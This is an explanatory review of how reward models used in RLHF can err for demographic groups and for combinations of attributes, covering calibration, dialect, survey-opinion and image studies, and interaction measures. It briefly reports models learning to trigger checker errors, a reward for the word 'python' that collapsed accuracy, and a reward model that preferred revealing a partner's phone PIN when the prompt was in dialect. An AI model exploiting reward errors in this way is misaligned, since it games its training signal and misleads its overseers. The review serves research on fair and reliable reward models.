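# Detecting reward model errors in small groups defined by combined attributes

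## Reward models and what counts as an error for a group of users

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems that write the answers, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They sometimes also use the numbers to pick the best of several drafts. Because one reward model is used to represent the preferences of many different people, it can be right on average and still wrong for some of them. Those people may share a combination of attributes, such as being women over 65, rather than any single one. There is little data on such small groups, so errors about them are hard to detect. It is also harder than it seems to define an error when the model is predicting people's preferences.

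### How a reward model learns

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such pairs. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one, mostly by their own idea of what "helpful" means. When the researchers decided which crowdworkers to keep working with, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

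To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Suppose the prompt asks how to start saving for retirement, and the model scores a short, direct answer at 2 and a long, cautious one at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the direct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The training loss for this pair is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the annotator chose the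 direct answer, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the annotator chose the cautious one. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Adding 100 to both scores makes them 102 and 101, but the difference is still 1, so the prediction and the loss don't change. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state in *Helping or Herding?* that for any reward model r, the model r(x, y) + C(x) fits the preference data equally well, where C(x) is a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. It could be 100 for the retirement question and −40 for a request for a poem. So if answers about gardening average 3 and answers about immigration law average 1, that alone does not show that the gardening answers are better, or that the model is unfair to people who ask about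 immigration. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise says that if people compare poems only with other poems and code only with other code, a comparison of scores across the two domains "is not grounded".

A developer can fix the constant for each prompt by convention. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians across several reward models, which makes no sense if each model has its own zero point, so they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in every pair toward zero. This gives the models a common zero, but it assumes that the typical pair of answers to one prompt is as good as the typical pair to any other, which may be false. In practice, a network that shares its parameters across prompts probably won't learn wildly different constants, but the preference data can't show whether the constants it learns are right.

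### What training does with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A single mistake in a one-off ranking gives one person a worse answer, but a consistent bias in the scores pushes repeated updates in the same direction until it becomes part of how the language model writes.

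*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that ideal training makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, modest differences in score become large differences in probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works through a case in which 80% of people prefer one of two answers. With β at 0.1, which is within the usual range, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

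Experiments with automatic answer checkers, which replace the reward model when training on mathematics or code, support the distinction between random and consistent errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the language model can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. In one of these studies, a model trained with the reward flipped on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) adds that a checker's overall error rate poorly predicts which of these outcomes will follow.

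Applying findings about checkers to reward models is partly a guess, because the two are different. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when all the learned reward models in a set shared an error, training amplified it, producing overlong summaries or chatbot answers in formulaic formats. However, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified setting that some reward errors do no harm. A wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never writes has very little effect, and an undeservedly low score for a mediocre answer can even speed up learning. An error in the reward model is therefore a reason to examine the language model it trained, but does not prove that any user got worse answers.

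### Asking, judging and being written about

A person can appear in preference data as the user who asks, as the annotator who judges the answers, or as someone the text is about. A single preference pair can involve different people in all three roles. For example, a 70-year-old woman might ask how to contest a pension decision, a 25-year-old man might judge the two replies, and one of the replies might describe "elderly applicants" in a condescending way.

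In some datasets, the same people write the prompts and judge the replies. This is true of the data Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers, and of PRISM and Community Alignment, two public datasets with background information on their participants. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on both public datasets in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. After release, the general public writes the prompts, but the judgments built into the model are still those of the annotators. Bai and colleagues say that users will prefer high-scoring answers at the predicted rate on the condition that "they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

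Researchers who test reward models for group errors define groups by different roles, often without much comment. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines groups by who would ask the question, using academic disciplines as a stand-in. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares reward models with the opinions of survey respondents, who act as judges, and separately tests for stereotypes about people the text describes. Data on "women over 65" could therefore be questions they would ask, judgments they make, or texts about them. A reward model may score texts about older women without prejudice and still predict poorly what older women prefer to read.

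### Wrong order, wrong probability, wrong level

The simplest error a reward model can make for a group is to rank the wrong answer first. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, and a group's accuracy is this share among its own pairs. That accuracy should be compared with the highest achievable accuracy, which is seldom 100%. If members of a group split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a perfect predictor of the group agrees with only 60% of their judgments.

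A reward model can also get the order right and the probability wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the pairs to which a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% turn out as predicted. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the pairs into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

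ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Suppose a reward model is tested on 1,000 pairs of answers, sorted into two bins. In the first bin, of 600 pairs, the model's average predicted probability that people will choose its favored answer is 60%, but they choose it 55% of the time. In the second, of 400 pairs, the predicted probability is 90% and the observed frequency is 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. People still choose the favored answer more often than not in both bins, so ranking accuracy does not reveal the overconfidence. As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, the analyst also has to enter every pair in both orders. If the preferred answer always came first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin.

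Wrong probabilities matter for training even when the reward model ranks responses correctly, because the size of a score gap affects the size of the update. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for programming agents, shows that the calibration gap at a given score directly multiplies into the update.

A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for particular groups of users. *RewardUQ*, which compares reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, found ECE below 0.1 on a common test set, and Bai and colleagues found their helpfulness model very well calibrated, but both results are averages over everybody in the test data. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain in two different seasonal patterns. It rains on 20% of days in one and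 40% in the other, so if the two are equally common, the forecasts look perfect overall but are wrong in each. Errors for age groups with different tastes can cancel out in the same way, which is why a stricter standard, multicalibration, requires approximate calibration in many overlapping groups at once. When ECE is computed separately for a small group, it can be well above zero even if the model is perfectly calibrated, because the formula adds up absolute gaps and chance alone produces some. Ten pairs with a true and correctly stated probability of 70% will show a gap of about 0.11 on average.

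A reward model may also give lower scores to answers in a group's language or on its topics, even when they are as good as other answers. Song and colleagues count this as an error when the average scores for equally good answers to prompts typical of two groups differ by more than a small tolerance. They took titles and abstracts of scientific papers from eight disciplines, had reward models score each abstract as an answer to a request for an abstract, and compared the average scores across disciplines.

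Titles in economics and titles in physics are different prompts, and the training loss does not determine the constant C(x) added to each prompt's scores. A difference between the average scores could therefore reflect a real tilt against economists' work or an arbitrary offset, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that reward functions which differ only by such a constant lead to the same ideal language model, so a pure offset between topics should do no damage in that kind of training. It would do damage if a developer kept only answers above a fixed score for further training, because the low-scoring group's topics would then drop out.

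Language is easier to test than topic because the prompt can be held fixed, so the constant cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from another's. Bai and colleagues did this for gender. They had the model score completions such as "The CEO was a lady" and "The CEO was a gentleman" as replies to the same request, and looked only at differences because they considered single scores "not directly meaningful". The same design would work for two equally good replies to one prompt, one of them in a regional dialect, but not for dialect in the prompt itself, because that changes x and the constant may not cancel.

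### Error or disagreement

Suppose that 70% of the majority prefer a direct answer to a heavily qualified one, but only 30% of a small group do. If the group share, the fraction of the population in the small group, is p = 5%, then 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68% of all people prefer the direct answer. A reward model that has learned this average predicts a 68% chance that a person prefers the direct answer, which is exactly calibrated for the population as a whole. Its ranking agrees with 68% of all judgments, while a model given each person's group could reach 70%. Within the small group, the first model's ranking agrees with only 30% of judgments (the reverse order would agree with 70%), and its predicted probability is 38 points too high. This error lowers overall accuracy by only two points.

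Training then amplifies the reward model's preference for the direct answer. Under Slocum and colleagues' formula, if β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the trained language model gives the direct answer about 99.95% of the time. Most people in the small group, and a sizable minority of those in the majority, therefore get the answer they would have rejected.

Nobody in this example made a mistake, unless the 30% and the 70% are partly noise, which is still disputed. Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, and Slocum and colleagues, who trained on the same data, attribute much of the disagreement to chance. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) treats annotators' disagreement as real diversity of preference. Both explanations can be true of different pairs.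 But random errors should not correlate with age or schooling, so a split that recurs by group over many prompts is hard to attribute to carelessness.

If the purpose of a reward model is to predict the average person's preference, then 68% is the correct output and the 38-point gap reflects a real difference between people rather than a model error. On this view, even leaving the small group out of the data hardly matters for the pair above, because the estimate would only rise from 68% to 70%. The model would still fail if it misestimated the general preference on prompts that come mostly from the small group, for which there is little training data.

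If the purpose is to serve each user, the same output is a failure for most of the small group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes this argument from a 60/40 split between people who like directness and people who like caveats, and adds that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. More data of the same kind would not help. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences because the majority dominates the data. A model that sees only a prompt and two answers also cannot rank them differently for different readers unless it is given some information about the reader. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists separate reward models for separate groups as an option, but objects that this assumes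 stable, coherent groups, while real preferences shift and group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary.

Advocates of serving each user would presumably agree that this does not extend to asserting falsehoods that users prefer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A language model should learn that the misconception exists, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. When most of a group prefers a false answer, a reward model that ranks the true answer higher has mispredicted the group's preference, but it has not failed the group.

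A reward model's purpose determines whose judgments an auditor has to collect. If the model is meant to represent the population's average judgment, the auditor needs a cross-section of the population to judge answers to the small group's prompts. Testing a model meant to serve each user requires judgments from members of the group, and there may be very few of them.

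## What studies of reward models have found about groups

Judgments from members of small groups are scarce and expensive, so most researchers who test reward models for group errors use a substitute. Song and colleagues used academic papers because, they explain, no public dataset of user prompts from companies like OpenAI or Anthropic includes demographic data, and judging answers by each group's own preferences would require more annotators. Others have used opinion surveys, machine-translated dialect, pictures and simulated raters. The choice of substitute largely determines whether a study can detect a wrong order, a wrong probability or a wrong average level of scores.

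### Average scores for academic fields

Song and colleagues checked whether reward models score some groups at the wrong level. They collected 2,000 papers from each of eight fields on the preprint server arXiv: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, systems science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. They had eight models score the abstracts, which they assume are equally good because experts wrote them all. The models came from RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models by their accuracy on test pairs.

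All eight models gave the fields different average scores. Depending on the model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly, though with 16,000 abstracts even small differences are statistically significant. An analysis of variance compared the variation between fields with the variation within them. The reported F statistics (70 to 518) imply that the field accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores for the least affected model and about 18% for the most affected.

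Their results also don't support their conclusion that better reward models are fairer. They base it on the two models at the top of RewardBench, which had the smallest gaps. But they calculated each gap by dividing the largest difference between two fields by the model's average score, which depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the field averages run from 1 to 2 and the overall average is 1.5, the gap is 67%. Adding 100 to every score would reduce the gap to about 1% without changing any prediction. One model has a gap of −112%, so its average score must be negative. The top-ranked model has a gap of 12%, but its F statistic, which isn't affected by adding a constant to all scores, is the second highest of the eight.

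The main finding has a related problem. Every title is a different prompt, so the differences between fields could be harmless offsets. For five of the other seven models, the field averages correlate at more than 0.8 with those of the top-ranked model, which counts against pure accident. Song and colleagues suspect a bias that comes from similar training data and methods. But similar training could also produce similar offsets, and for the remaining two models the correlation is negative. A more informative test would give a model two abstracts for the same title, one of them with a deliberate flaw, and check whether it picks the sound one as often in economics as in physics. Because both abstracts share a prompt, the offset would cancel, and the test would measure how the model ranks them.

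It is unclear how well academic fields stand in for demographic groups. Song and colleagues count occupation as a group identity, and economists presumably ask for more economics abstracts than physicists do. However, no economist judged any of the answers, so we can't tell from the study whether the models mispredict what economists prefer. The abstracts may also differ by field in ways that are known to affect reward model scores, such as length. To keep the groups from overlapping, the researchers kept only papers listed under a single field. This removed the papers that belong to two fields, the nearest thing in the data to a combined group.

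### Survey opinions and stereotypes

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle compares scores only for answers to the same question, which avoids the problem of the constant. The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 groups defined by 12 attributes such as age, income and religion. Elle scored every answer option with seven open reward models, then turned each question's scores into percentages with the softmax function, which extends the logistic formula to more than two options.

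The alignment between a model and a group is 1 when their percentages are identical. It is lower when turning one set of percentages into the other requires moving more probability or moving it further. This score comes closest to measuring wrong probabilities because it compares a model's percentages with observed frequencies.

The choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, which Elle also tested, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. But on OpinionQA, the order of groups by alignment tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. Agreement between models was strong for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), weaker for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05). Alignment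 was relatively high for people with low incomes and relatively low for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

Some of this agreement could arise without the models sharing any opinions. Suppose a model has no view on a question and gives 25% to each of four ordered options. A group that splits evenly then has the maximum alignment of 1, while a group that splits 10/20/30/40 has an alignment of 0.83. If all seven models produce fairly flat percentages, they will all rank divided groups above groups with firm opinions, which would fit the low ranks of people with extreme views. Comparing each group with a flat distribution would show how much of the ranking this explains. Small groups are also at a disadvantage because their percentages are noisier, and noise tends to increase the distance between a group's percentages and a model's.

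Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to which chatbot responses people prefer. For example, one survey question is how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Someone who answers "definitely" might still prefer a response that explains the uncertainty.

Elle also tried telling the models whose opinion to predict, for example by adding a line saying the respondent was born female. This had very little effect, and most models matched the target groups better without the description. Giving an existing reward model information about the reader apparently isn't enough if nobody has trained the model to use it.

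Two other datasets concern the people a text describes. In BBQ, one question says that a Christian and a Muslim fled the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that we can't tell, so a model that scores "The Muslim" highest is wrong. Two of the seven models leaned toward stereotyped answers and two toward "unknown", but all of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. In StereoSet, models choose between a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. Three of the models didn't clearly prefer the relevant sentences to the irrelevant ones, so their choices of stereotypes may reflect poor comprehension more than prejudice.

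### Dialect in prompts and answers

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately 17 reward models ranked answers when the dialect changed. They took 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, nearly all in mainstream American English, and made a second version of each in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. One program applied 10 grammatical rules to the prompt and both answers, and another changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. All 17 models ranked the preferred answer first less often in the AAL version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and by 1 to 7 points for individual models. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them after a correction for the number of models tested.

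Some reversals matter more than one might expect from an average of 4 points. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The study does not show what AAL speakers prefer. The labels come from the original pairs, and Mire and colleagues assume that translation does not change which answer is better. Some labels are not human judgments, because RewardBench sometimes pairs answers from a strong and a weak language model and counts the strong model's as preferred. The translations are also not quite natural. In an earlier evaluation, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling program's output 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness, so strange spelling may explain part of the drop.

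A second experiment gives some support to this suspicion. Mire and colleagues compared the scores of texts in the two varieties. All 17 models favored mainstream English when the answers were machine-translated. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored AAL and two showed no significant preference. However, most of the human-written texts were social media posts without a prompt, which reward models are not built to score, so this comparison is also an imperfect test.

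A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found that the direction of the difference depended on the task. It gave ten reward models reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (another name for AAL), each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models gave the two versions significantly different scores. On average, the models scored the standard version 0.43 higher for problems about algorithms, and the dialect version 0.08 higher for logic and 0.14 higher for planning. The difference for mathematics was not significant. All of these gaps were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

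Elle also had the models score single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than words that occurred only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". I don't think a reward model's developer should read much into this comparison, because "calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any dialect.

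The two dialect studies are compatible because they measure different things. Elle changes the prompt and so measures differences in score, while Mire and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt and so measure how the model ranks them. Suppose a model scores a good answer at 2.0 and a bad one at 1.0 in standard English, and at 2.3 and 2.4 in dialect. The good answer's score rises by 0.3 in dialect, which looks like a preference for dialect, but the model now ranks the bad answer first. A loss of accuracy is more worrying than score gaps that change direction from task to task, which are roughly what arbitrary offsets would produce.

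Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models scored answers in mainstream English higher than answers in African American Language (AAL), even when the prompt was in AAL. Both answers had the same prompt, so the difference in scores reflects a real preference between the answers, at least for translated text. Whether that preference is an error depends on what users want. The researchers cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

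### Predicting the choices of unseen people

Verhoeven and colleagues used real preferences to test how well reward models predict the choices of people missing from the training data. They trained the same small model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, with each user's pairs included in 20 subsets and left out of five. For every pair, they compared the average probability that the models gave to the user's actual choice when the user was in the training data and when the user was not. The difference measures memorization, so averages of 90% with the user and 50% without would give 40 points. A lower average for unseen users does not necessarily mean more ranking errors, because the average also falls when a model ranks the user's choice first but with less certainty.

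In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from users who had at most completed secondary school. The researchers looked for differences in English proficiency and in the topics these users discussed, and found none. What set the users apart was how they had joined. The dataset's creators had run a second recruitment wave to bring in less-educated people, and nearly everyone in this group came from it. As percentages of all users (rounded, so they add up to 101), the figures are:

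| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| At most secondary school | 2% | 13% |
| More education | 85% | 1% |

With numbers like these, a difference between the waves will look like a difference in education. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of choices by people in the first wave and 60% of those by people in the second, and education makes no difference. Its accuracy will be about 61% for the less-educated group and 70% for everyone else. The second wave might have differed in instructions, timing or the people it attracted, and the dataset's creators say little about how they recruited participants.

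Separating the two explanations would require comparing people with the same education across waves. In the subset of about 770 users that Verhoeven and colleagues used, that comparison would rest on roughly 15 less-educated people from the first wave and 8 more-educated people from the second. An education effect may still exist, but it would be hard to detect with so few people. Its size is also uncertain, because the researchers inferred it from a second model that predicts performance from many features at once. User characteristics alone explained only about 3% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs.

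Using simulated raters avoids this confusion because the researcher decides how they differ. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed three groups of 20 raters to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons. A single reward model trained on all groups ranked 46.9% of the test pairs correctly, ranging from 40.3% for the worst-served group to 56.2% for the best-served. The researchers then sorted raters into three clusters by their choices and trained a separate model for each cluster. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

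Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate, but their groups are all the same size, so none is a majority. They use the label for the group on which the single model is most accurate. That model is also less accurate than random guessing, so it is weak evidence of what reward models learn from mixed data.

The test set is also small. It contains 15 people, a quarter of the raters, and so about 243 comparisons, or 81 per group if they divide evenly. With so few comparisons, even a model that was equally accurate for all three groups would show an average gap of about 9 points between the best and worst groups by chance. The remaining gap of 9.6 points is therefore no evidence of unfairness, and the reduction from 15.9 could be partly luck. The rise in overall accuracy is too large to be explained by chance, and it suggests that separate models help when tastes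 conflict. The arithmetic behind the claim that averaging favors a majority is still sound, but this experiment doesn't test the claim.

### Combinations of attributes

Of all these lines of work, only one on images tests a combination of attributes. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied reward models that score how well a picture fits a text prompt or how much people will like it. They used sets of pictures that differ mainly in the apparent race and gender of the person shown, and for each prompt they fitted the equation

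score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

The last term is the interaction, the part of the score that the separate effects of race and gender do not explain. Each fit uses a single prompt, so the constant cannot create a false difference between groups. The differences in score level between groups are therefore real differences in how the model scores them, unlike the differences between academic fields.

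Abdel Magid and colleagues report that race, gender and their interaction all predict the scores. When they listed the 30 prompts with the largest interactions for each model, an average of 23 named an occupation, but this doesn't show how large the interactions are. They also counted a coefficient as significant at p < 0.05, a threshold that about one in 20 coefficients would pass by chance if there were no effect. The pictures in a set sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background, which could also affect the scores.

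The researchers also showed that such biases can change what a system produces. They gave an image generator prompts that did not mention race or gender, and repeatedly adjusted its random starting noise to raise the reward score. With one reward model, 76% of the pictures that initially showed a non-White person ended up showing someone a classifier labeled White. With another, 89% did. In a separate test, a third reward model raised the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These figures cover race and gender separately, so they do not measure how much harm comes from the interaction between the two.

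This design works because researchers can generate as many pictures of Black women in a given occupation as they need, which they can't do with Black women's preferences. The study is about people in pictures, so it doesn't show whether reward models predict the choices of any combined group of users.

None of the six studies of text reward models described above reports an error rate for users who share two or more attributes, so there are no group sizes to compare. Studies outside these six may have audited such groups.

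*Reward Model Perspectives* comes closest to studying groups defined by combined attributes. Its definition of a group explicitly allows combinations, and one of its conclusions is that the models best match "people from the American South with lower levels of formal education". But the rankings treat region and education separately, so Southerners and people with little schooling could each rank well even if Southerners with little schooling do not. Researchers could check this with the same survey data, since a combined group is a subset of the same respondents.

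A more basic obstacle is that preference datasets can include too few people from a combined group. Verhoeven and colleagues break down the participants in PRISM by ethnicity and region, and several of the combinations contain only one person.

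## Errors that appear only where attributes combine

A model can treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, and still treat Black women very differently from Black men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a classifier that labels each person positive or negative. In the example, race and sex are independent, and each splits the population in half. The classifier gives a positive label to all Black men and all white women, and to no one else, so half of each sex and half of each race get one. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find nothing wrong, even though every Black man gets a positive label and no Black woman does. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and prove that searching a large collection of groups for it can be computationally hard.

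Each combined group in that example is a quarter of the population. In preference data, the affected group is often much smaller. Suppose 20% of a reward model's users have attribute A, 10% have attribute B, and the two are independent, so 2% have both. The model ranks the wrong answer first on 45% of preference pairs for users with both attributes and on 25% for everyone else. The average error for A is (18 × 25% + 2 × 45%) / 20 = 27%. The same calculation gives 29% for B and 25.4% overall. An auditor who sees only these three averages has little reason to suspect that the model does barely better than chance for 2% of users.

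### Hidden errors, sums and interactions

An error is hidden by averaging when a combined group's error rate is far from the overall rate, but the rates of the single-attribute groups that contain it are close to the overall rate. That definition concerns what an auditor can see. Whether the combined group's error is a sum or an interaction is a separate matter, and it depends on the additive prediction, the error expected if each attribute contributes its own effect and nothing more. For independent attributes:

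additive prediction = average for A + average for B − overall average

The overall average has to come off once because both single-attribute averages already include it. If the combined group's error equals this prediction, the error is simply the sum of two single-attribute errors. The interaction is the difference between the two:

interaction = average for A and B combined − average for A − average for B + overall average

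In the example, the additive prediction is 27 + 29 − 25.4 = 30.6%, and the interaction is 45 − 30.6 = 14.4 percentage points. A second reward model could make exactly as many errors for the combined group without any interaction, if A added 8 points to the error rate and B added 12:

| Error rate | Interaction only | Addition only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute (72% of users) | 25% | 25% |
| A only (18%) | 25% | 33% |
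| B only (8%) | 25% | 37% |
| Both (2%) | 45% | 45% |
| Average for A | 27% | 34.2% |
| Average for B | 29% | 38.6% |
| Overall average | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| Additive prediction for both | 30.6% | 45% |
| Interaction | 14.4 points | 0 |

The error for people with two attributes can be large while the average for each attribute looks normal only if the attributes interact. When effects simply add, the combined group's distance from the overall average is the sum of the two single-attribute distances, so two gaps of 2 points produce a gap of at most 4. The gap can be larger with more attributes. If five attributes each add 2 points, a person with all five is 10 points above average. An interaction can also show up in the single-attribute averages. If the error for people with both attributes in the right-hand column were 60%, the attributes would interact, and the averages for A and B would still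 be visibly high.

The size of an interaction depends on the formula. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, take the error rate of the group with both attributes, subtract the rates for A only and B only, and add the rate for neither. For the left-hand column this gives 45 − 25 − 25 + 25 = 20 points, the full excess. The formula based on averages gives 14.4 because the combined group's own errors raise the averages it is compared with. When the attributes are independent, this result equals the four-group figure multiplied by (1 − share of A) × (1 − share of B), here 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If each attribute covered half the users, the same 20-point excess would be reported as 5 points. Auditors who compare interactions across attributes of different sizes should therefore use the four-group formula, or at least state which one they used.

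The formula based on averages can also go wrong when attributes are correlated, as age and income are. Suppose 8 in 10 people with B also have A, and only A affects the error rate, which is 35% with A and 25% without it. If the average error rates are 35% for people with A, 33% for people with B and 27% overall, the formula predicts 41% for people with both. Their actual rate is 35%, so the formula gives an interaction of −6 points where none exists. A regression that estimates both effects at once avoids this error because it compares people with and without B who have the same value of A.

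### Probabilities or log-odds

Whether two effects add up also depends on the scale. The odds of an error are p / (1 − p), where p is the error rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Take these error rates:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Odds | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

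Each attribute adds 15 percentage points to the error rate, so adding the two effects predicts a rate of 40% for people with both. The observed rate is 50%, which is an interaction of 10 points. On the log-odds scale, each attribute adds 1.10, which predicts −2.20 + 1.10 + 1.10 = 0. This equals the observed value, so there is no interaction on that scale. If the combined group's error rate had been 40%, there would have been an interaction on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale.

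This matters for reward models because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the predicted preference. Suppose a model scores the answer that people prefer 0.5 higher than the other one for people with neither attribute A nor attribute B, and each attribute reduces this gap by 0.3. The gap is then 0.2 for people with one attribute and −0.1 for people with both, so the model ranks the pair incorrectly only for people with both. An auditor would correctly find an interaction in the ranking errors but none in the score gaps, where the two effects simply add.

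VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact when measured by risk differences, by risk ratios or by both. A reader who is told only that there is "an interaction" therefore learns little more than that both factors matter. They recommend reporting both measures, but consider risk differences essential because these show how many people are affected. In one of their data sets, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the two effects predicts a risk of about 1.5% for people with both exposures, so the interaction is large and positive on the additive scale. Multiplying the two risk ratios predicts 53 times the risk of people with neither exposure, but the observed risk is only 41 times as high, so the interaction is negative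 on that scale. Yet if the figures reflect causes, removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cases, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers.

For the same reason, I expect most auditors of reward models to care first about the probability scale, on which a difference of 10 percentage points means 100 more wrong predictions in every 1,000. They may have to request results on that scale, because logistic regression, the usual tool for yes-or-no outcomes, tests for interactions in log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed interactions but only one study reported an additive measure. The log-odds result is still useful because it can show whether two ordinary shifts in the scores would explain the pattern.

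Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the error rates. In the 20%/10% example, three groups have the same error rate and one has a higher rate. Any such change leaves the three equal and the fourth higher, so the attributes still raise the error rate only in combination. The interaction in Kearns and colleagues' example also remains, because being Black raises a man's chance of a positive label from the classifier and lowers a woman's.

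### Worse than either attribute alone

Many audits of language models use a simpler rule and report a combination as intersectional if it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a combination can meet this rule just because the separate effects of its attributes add up. For example, the second reward model in the first table has an error of 45% for people with both attributes, well above the averages for A and B, even though the attributes don't interact.

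*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of comparison. The researchers had four language models explain science and mathematics problems to invented Indian and American students, and found that the difficulty of the explanations differed by up to 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and most marginalized profiles. They call the effects non-additive because the gaps are "larger than any single dimension predicts". But three attributes worth 0.85 grade levels each would add up to the same gap. Their data may contain interactions, but this comparison can't establish them.

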